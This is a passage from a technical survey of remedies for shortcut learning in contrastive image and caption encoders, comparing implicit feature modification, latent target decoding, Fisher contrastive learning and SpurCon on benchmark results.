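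SimCLR is also a weak baseline here. MoCo-v2, a contrastive method that keeps a queue of negatives from earlier batches, reached 77% accuracy on the CIFAR objects without any remedy for shortcut learning. On ordinary photographs from STL-10, adding the multistage procedure to MoCo-v2 improved accuracy by just over two percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to CLIP. They started each stage from the original weights and trained only the last six blocks of the image encoder, so four stages need 75% more parameters than one encoder, whereas four full encoders would need 300% more. They tested it on MMVP, a benchmark built from Tong and colleagues' pairs of pictures that CLIP encodes too similarly. Average accuracy rose from 20.0% to 32.6% for a large CLIP model and from 19.3% to 24.4% for a smaller one.

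The large model improved most on the state of objects, from 26.7% to 73.3%, and on colour and appearance, from 40.0% to 80.0%. Accuracy on orientation and direction fell from 26.7% to 6.7%, even though the joined vector still included the original encoder's output. A plain dot product adds up the similarities from all stages, so three encoders that don't encode direction can outweigh one that does. A trained classifier could give more weight to the encoder that does.

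These scores are uncertain. They move in steps of 6.7 points, which suggests about 15 items per attribute, so the fall in orientation amounts to three items. MMVP also consists of pairs chosen because CLIP had trouble telling them apart, and almost any further training would probably separate some of them. A version of CLIP with the same extra training but ordinary negatives would be a better comparison than the original model.

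### A margin on the similarity scores

Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification, which changes the encoded vectors, not the images. During training, the method moves the positive and negative vectors a short distance in whatever direction increases the loss most.

For one anchor with vector $v$, let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the positive, and $p_i$ the probability that it gives negative $i$. The gradients of the InfoNCE loss are

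$$\nabla_{v^+}\ell=-(1-p)\,\frac{v}{\tau},\qquad \nabla_{v_i^-}\ell=p_i\,\frac{v}{\tau}.$$

Both lie along the anchor's vector, and their directions stay the same wherever the other vectors move. If the adversary may move each vector by at most $\varepsilon$, its best choice is therefore to replace $v^+$ with $v^+-\varepsilon v$ and every $v_i^-$ with $v_i^-+\varepsilon v$. Since $v$ has length one, this lowers the positive's similarity score $s^+$ by $\varepsilon$ and raises each negative's score $s_i$ by $\varepsilon$. The new loss is

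$$\ell_\varepsilon=-\log\frac{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{(s_i+\varepsilon)/\tau}}
=\log\Big(1+e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}\sum_i e^{(s_i-s^+)/\tau}\Big).$$

Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one. The method takes two lines of code and adds no noticeable computation.

The last form of the equation is equivalent to counting each negative $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ times. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, that factor is 1.5 at a temperature of 0.5 and 7.4 at a temperature of 0.1. If the ordinary loss gives the positive a probability of 99%, a factor of 7.4 lowers it to 93%, and the gradient on the positive becomes about seven times as large. The loss therefore pushes an encoder that has learned an easy cue more strongly to keep improving.

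Robinson and colleagues describe the method as removing the features that the encoder currently uses. The equation supports a weaker reading, because all the negatives gain the same factor and no term identifies a particular feature. The loss only requires a wider margin between the positive and the negatives, which the encoder can achieve by learning another feature or by more clearly separating the values of one it already uses.

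They also looked up the photograph whose vector was closest to each altered vector. After a small change to a car's vector, the closest photograph showed a different car of similar colour and pose, and after a large change it showed a different type of vehicle. This is weak evidence that the altered vectors correspond to altered images, since the search returns a real photograph for any vector.

On Trifeature, the method with $\varepsilon=0.1$ improved the readout of shape, texture and colour at each of three temperatures, averaged over three runs. On STL-digits, it improved the readout of objects only slightly but didn't harm that of digits. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it raised MoCo-v2's accuracy from 80.4% to 81.1%, averaged over five runs. This gain is small but consistent, and it doesn't show that a shortcut had caused the lower accuracy.

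On lung scans, the features explained 61.5% of the variance in one breathing measure, up from 56.6%. Scores for breathlessness and two signs of emphysema hardly changed.

When Zhang and colleagues ran the method on CIFAR-MNIST, object accuracy was 11%, close to chance, compared with 29% for plain SimCLR. On Trifeature, shape accuracy rose from 81% to 99%. Robinson and colleagues say that the method isn't suited to removing pixel-level shortcuts and gives no direct way to find out which features it has modified.

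### A second task for the caption encoder

Bleeker and others developed latent target decoding for models that match images with captions. A small decoder takes the caption encoder's vector for a caption and is trained to reproduce the vector that Sentence-BERT, an existing text encoder, gives the same caption. This gives the caption encoder a task it can't do well by keeping only an easy cue.

Predicting Sentence-BERT's vector has an advantage over generating the caption word by word, because a word-by-word decoder can predict many words from the ones before them and so may need little information from the caption's vector.

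Designers can add the decoding error to the InfoNCE loss with a fixed weight, or set an upper limit $\eta$ on it. In the second version, the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{InfoNCE}}+\lambda\left(\frac{L_{\text{recon}}}{\eta}-1\right).$$

Training adjusts the encoder to lower $L$ and adjusts $\lambda$ to raise $L$. While the decoding error is above $\eta$, $\lambda$ keeps growing, which pushes the encoder more strongly to preserve the caption's content. Once the error falls below $\eta$, $\lambda$ shrinks.

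The method assumes that Sentence-BERT's vector contains everything important in the caption. It also acts directly on only the caption encoder. The image encoder benefits because it has to match richer caption vectors, but training still doesn't reward it for encoding visual details that no caption mentions.

Bleeker and colleagues added matching numbers to images and captions, then compared latent target decoding with implicit feature modification. The table gives recall sums, out of a maximum of 600, on test data without the numbers. The InfoNCE results for training with numbers come from two separate sets of runs, one for each comparison.

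| Dataset and model | No numbers, InfoNCE | Numbers, InfoNCE | Numbers, feature modification | Numbers, target decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k, CLIP | 543.5 | 436.2 and 436.7 | 495.2 | 463.6 |
| Flickr30k, VSE++ | 409.0 | 3.4 and 2.9 | 3.2 | 274.6 |
| MS-COCO, CLIP | 447.5 | 149.4 and 159.4 | 235.5 | 223.4 |
| MS-COCO, VSE++ | 363.8 | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.7 | 71.3 |

Neither method restored performance to the level reached by training without numbers. For CLIP on Flickr30k, feature modification recovered about 55% of the lost performance and target decoding about 26%. On MS-COCO both recovered about a quarter, and the difference between them is too small to support a firm conclusion with three runs each.

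Feature modification did not help VSE++, which starts from random weights. This fits the weaker reading of that method, because every pair had its own number and the model could meet a wider margin by separating the numbers better. CLIP already had useful features before fine-tuning, so the stronger gradient could help preserve them. Target decoding worked for VSE++ because the decoder needs the caption's words even when the numbers identify the pair.

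On data without added numbers, the benefits were small. Target decoding raised VSE++'s score from 409.0 to 419.6 on Flickr30k and from 363.8 to 370.5 on MS-COCO, but did not help CLIP. Feature modification changed CLIP's scores by less than three points and slightly lowered those of VSE++. The large gains in the table therefore depend on an unusually strong shortcut.

Reconstruction can also harm some features. Robinson and colleagues mention earlier work in which combining contrastive training with an autoencoder prevented the suppression of some features but harmed others. A designer has to choose a reconstruction target that preserves the useful features.

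### A loss that adds up separate features

Fisher contrastive learning, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, replaces InfoNCE with a criterion from classical statistics. It treats each of the $N$ images in a batch as a class with two members, its two views. Let $z_i^{(1)}$ and $z_i^{(2)}$ be the vectors of the two views of image $i$, $\mu_i$ their average, and $\mu$ the average over the batch. Two matrices measure how much the vectors vary within images and between them:

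$$\Sigma_W=\frac{1}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^N\big(z_i^{(1)}-z_i^{(2)}\big)\big(z_i^{(1)}-z_i^{(2)}\big)^{\!\top},\qquad
\Sigma_B=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(\mu_i-\mu)(\mu_i-\mu)^{\!\top}.$$

The encoder learns to maximise $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W^{-1}\Sigma_B)$, with regularisation because $\Sigma_W$ may have no inverse. When the outputs are uncorrelated, this score divides the variance between images by the variance between views for each output, then sums the ratios.

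Suppose one output records the background and has a ratio of 90, and another could record shape with a ratio of 4. Adding shape raises the score from 90 to 94. The gain would still be 4 if the background's ratio were 10 or 1,000. In InfoNCE, by contrast, adding a second feature barely improves the objective once the first one identifies the image.

The criterion still favours strong cues. If the encoder makes the background output 10% steadier between views, that output's ratio rises from 90 to 100, which improves the score more than learning shape does. The encoder could also use several outputs to represent different functions of the same cue, each with a high ratio.

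Wu and colleagues prove that their method preserves features so that a linear readout can recover them. The proof covers only a selected set of directions with enough signal, which may exclude a subtle feature, and it relies on assumptions about how clearly those directions stand out from the rest. They report that the method outperformed SimCLR in all their experiments, including a simulation designed to cause suppression, but the test on 24 leukaemia patients is too small to confirm this. Nobody has yet compared the method with the other remedies on the same data, as Zhang and colleagues did for several older ones.

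Xue and colleagues had already suggested ways to prevent suppression without a new criterion, such as using different augmentations or giving the encoder more outputs, though adding outputs doesn't always help.

### Training with labels for the cue

Labels allow a method to target a cue directly. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for medical images, where signs of treatment can reveal a diagnosis. For example, a model can identify a collapsed lung from the tube in the patient's chest rather than from the lung itself.

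An expert first marks a few images with and without the cue, spread evenly over the diagnoses. The program averages the vectors of each marked group and gives every remaining image the cue label of the nearer average. A small network then learns to transform the vectors from a frozen encoder. Its loss treats images with the same diagnosis as positives, but gives some pairs more weight than others:

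- 4 for images of the same patient and diagnosis that differ in the cue;
- 2 for images that match in patient, diagnosis and cue;
- 1 for images that match only in diagnosis.

The first group matters most because the cue can't explain why those images belong together. If the data have no patient numbers, the method can still use the diagnosis and the cue, or it can group similar images another way. For Waterbirds, Nadir and colleagues grouped the images by the species names in the file paths.

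On Waterbirds, a linear classifier on the original CLIP vectors had 58.1% accuracy on its worst group. SpurCon raised this to 87.1% and average accuracy from 89.0% to 94.5%. The ordinary classifier reached 79.4% on its worst group when rare groups were given more weight, so the new loss accounts for a fair part of the improvement.

SpurCon raised worst-group accuracy on chest X-rays from 35.6% to 73.0%, but simple reweighting alone reached 71.0%. SpurCon's final classifier for these X-rays also used reweighting. Most of the gain therefore came from identifying which images contained medical devices and reweighting the data.

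SpurCon also did better than three older methods, but the comparison isn't quite fair because two of them used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, while SpurCon used encoders from CLIP and BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. Since those encoders stay frozen, SpurCon can strengthen an existing feature relative to a cue but can't restore a feature that the encoder has lost.

Deng and Yang's method uses class labels but doesn't need labels for the shortcut cue. One part of their loss pulls images of the same class together and pushes other classes away. The second part keeps the two augmented views of each image closer to each other than to anything else, which encourages the encoder to record more than the class. They report a 22.9% improvement over earlier contrastive losses on BiasedMNIST, a set of digit images with a built-in bias. The first part can still reward using the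 cue if it predicts the class, and the second can if the cue survives augmentation.

### Requirements, costs and evidence

The table lists each method's requirements, drawbacks and most convincing result. The results come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What the designer must know | Cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen augmentations | The cue, and whether later tasks need it | Little computation; removes the property for everyone | Colour changes raised SimCLR on ImageNet from 45.7% to 67.9% |
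| Learned changes to the input (Feature Dropout) | Nothing about the cue | Extra computation; can damage useful features | CIFAR objects rose from 29% to 78%, but digits fell from 98% to 86% |
| Lower temperature or harder negatives | Which features matter, to choose the setting | Little computation; can weaken easy features and worsen false negatives | Better shape and texture on Trifeature, with worse colour |
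| Multistage learning | A suitable number of clusters and stages | One training run per stage and longer vectors | CIFAR objects rose from 29% to 87% with no loss on digits |
| Implicit feature modification | A suitable margin | Almost none | All three Trifeature readouts improved; CLIP rose from 437 to 495 on Flickr30k with numbers |
| Latent target decoding | A text encoder that captures what matters | A decoder and a target vector for each caption | VSE++ rose from 3 to 275 on Flickr30k with numbers |
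| Fisher contrastive learning | Views that preserve the useful features | Matrix calculations for each batch | Better than SimCLR in its developers' own simulation |
| SpurCon | The classes, the cue and, ideally, which images belong together | Expert labels and a small network to train | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 58.1% to 87.1% |
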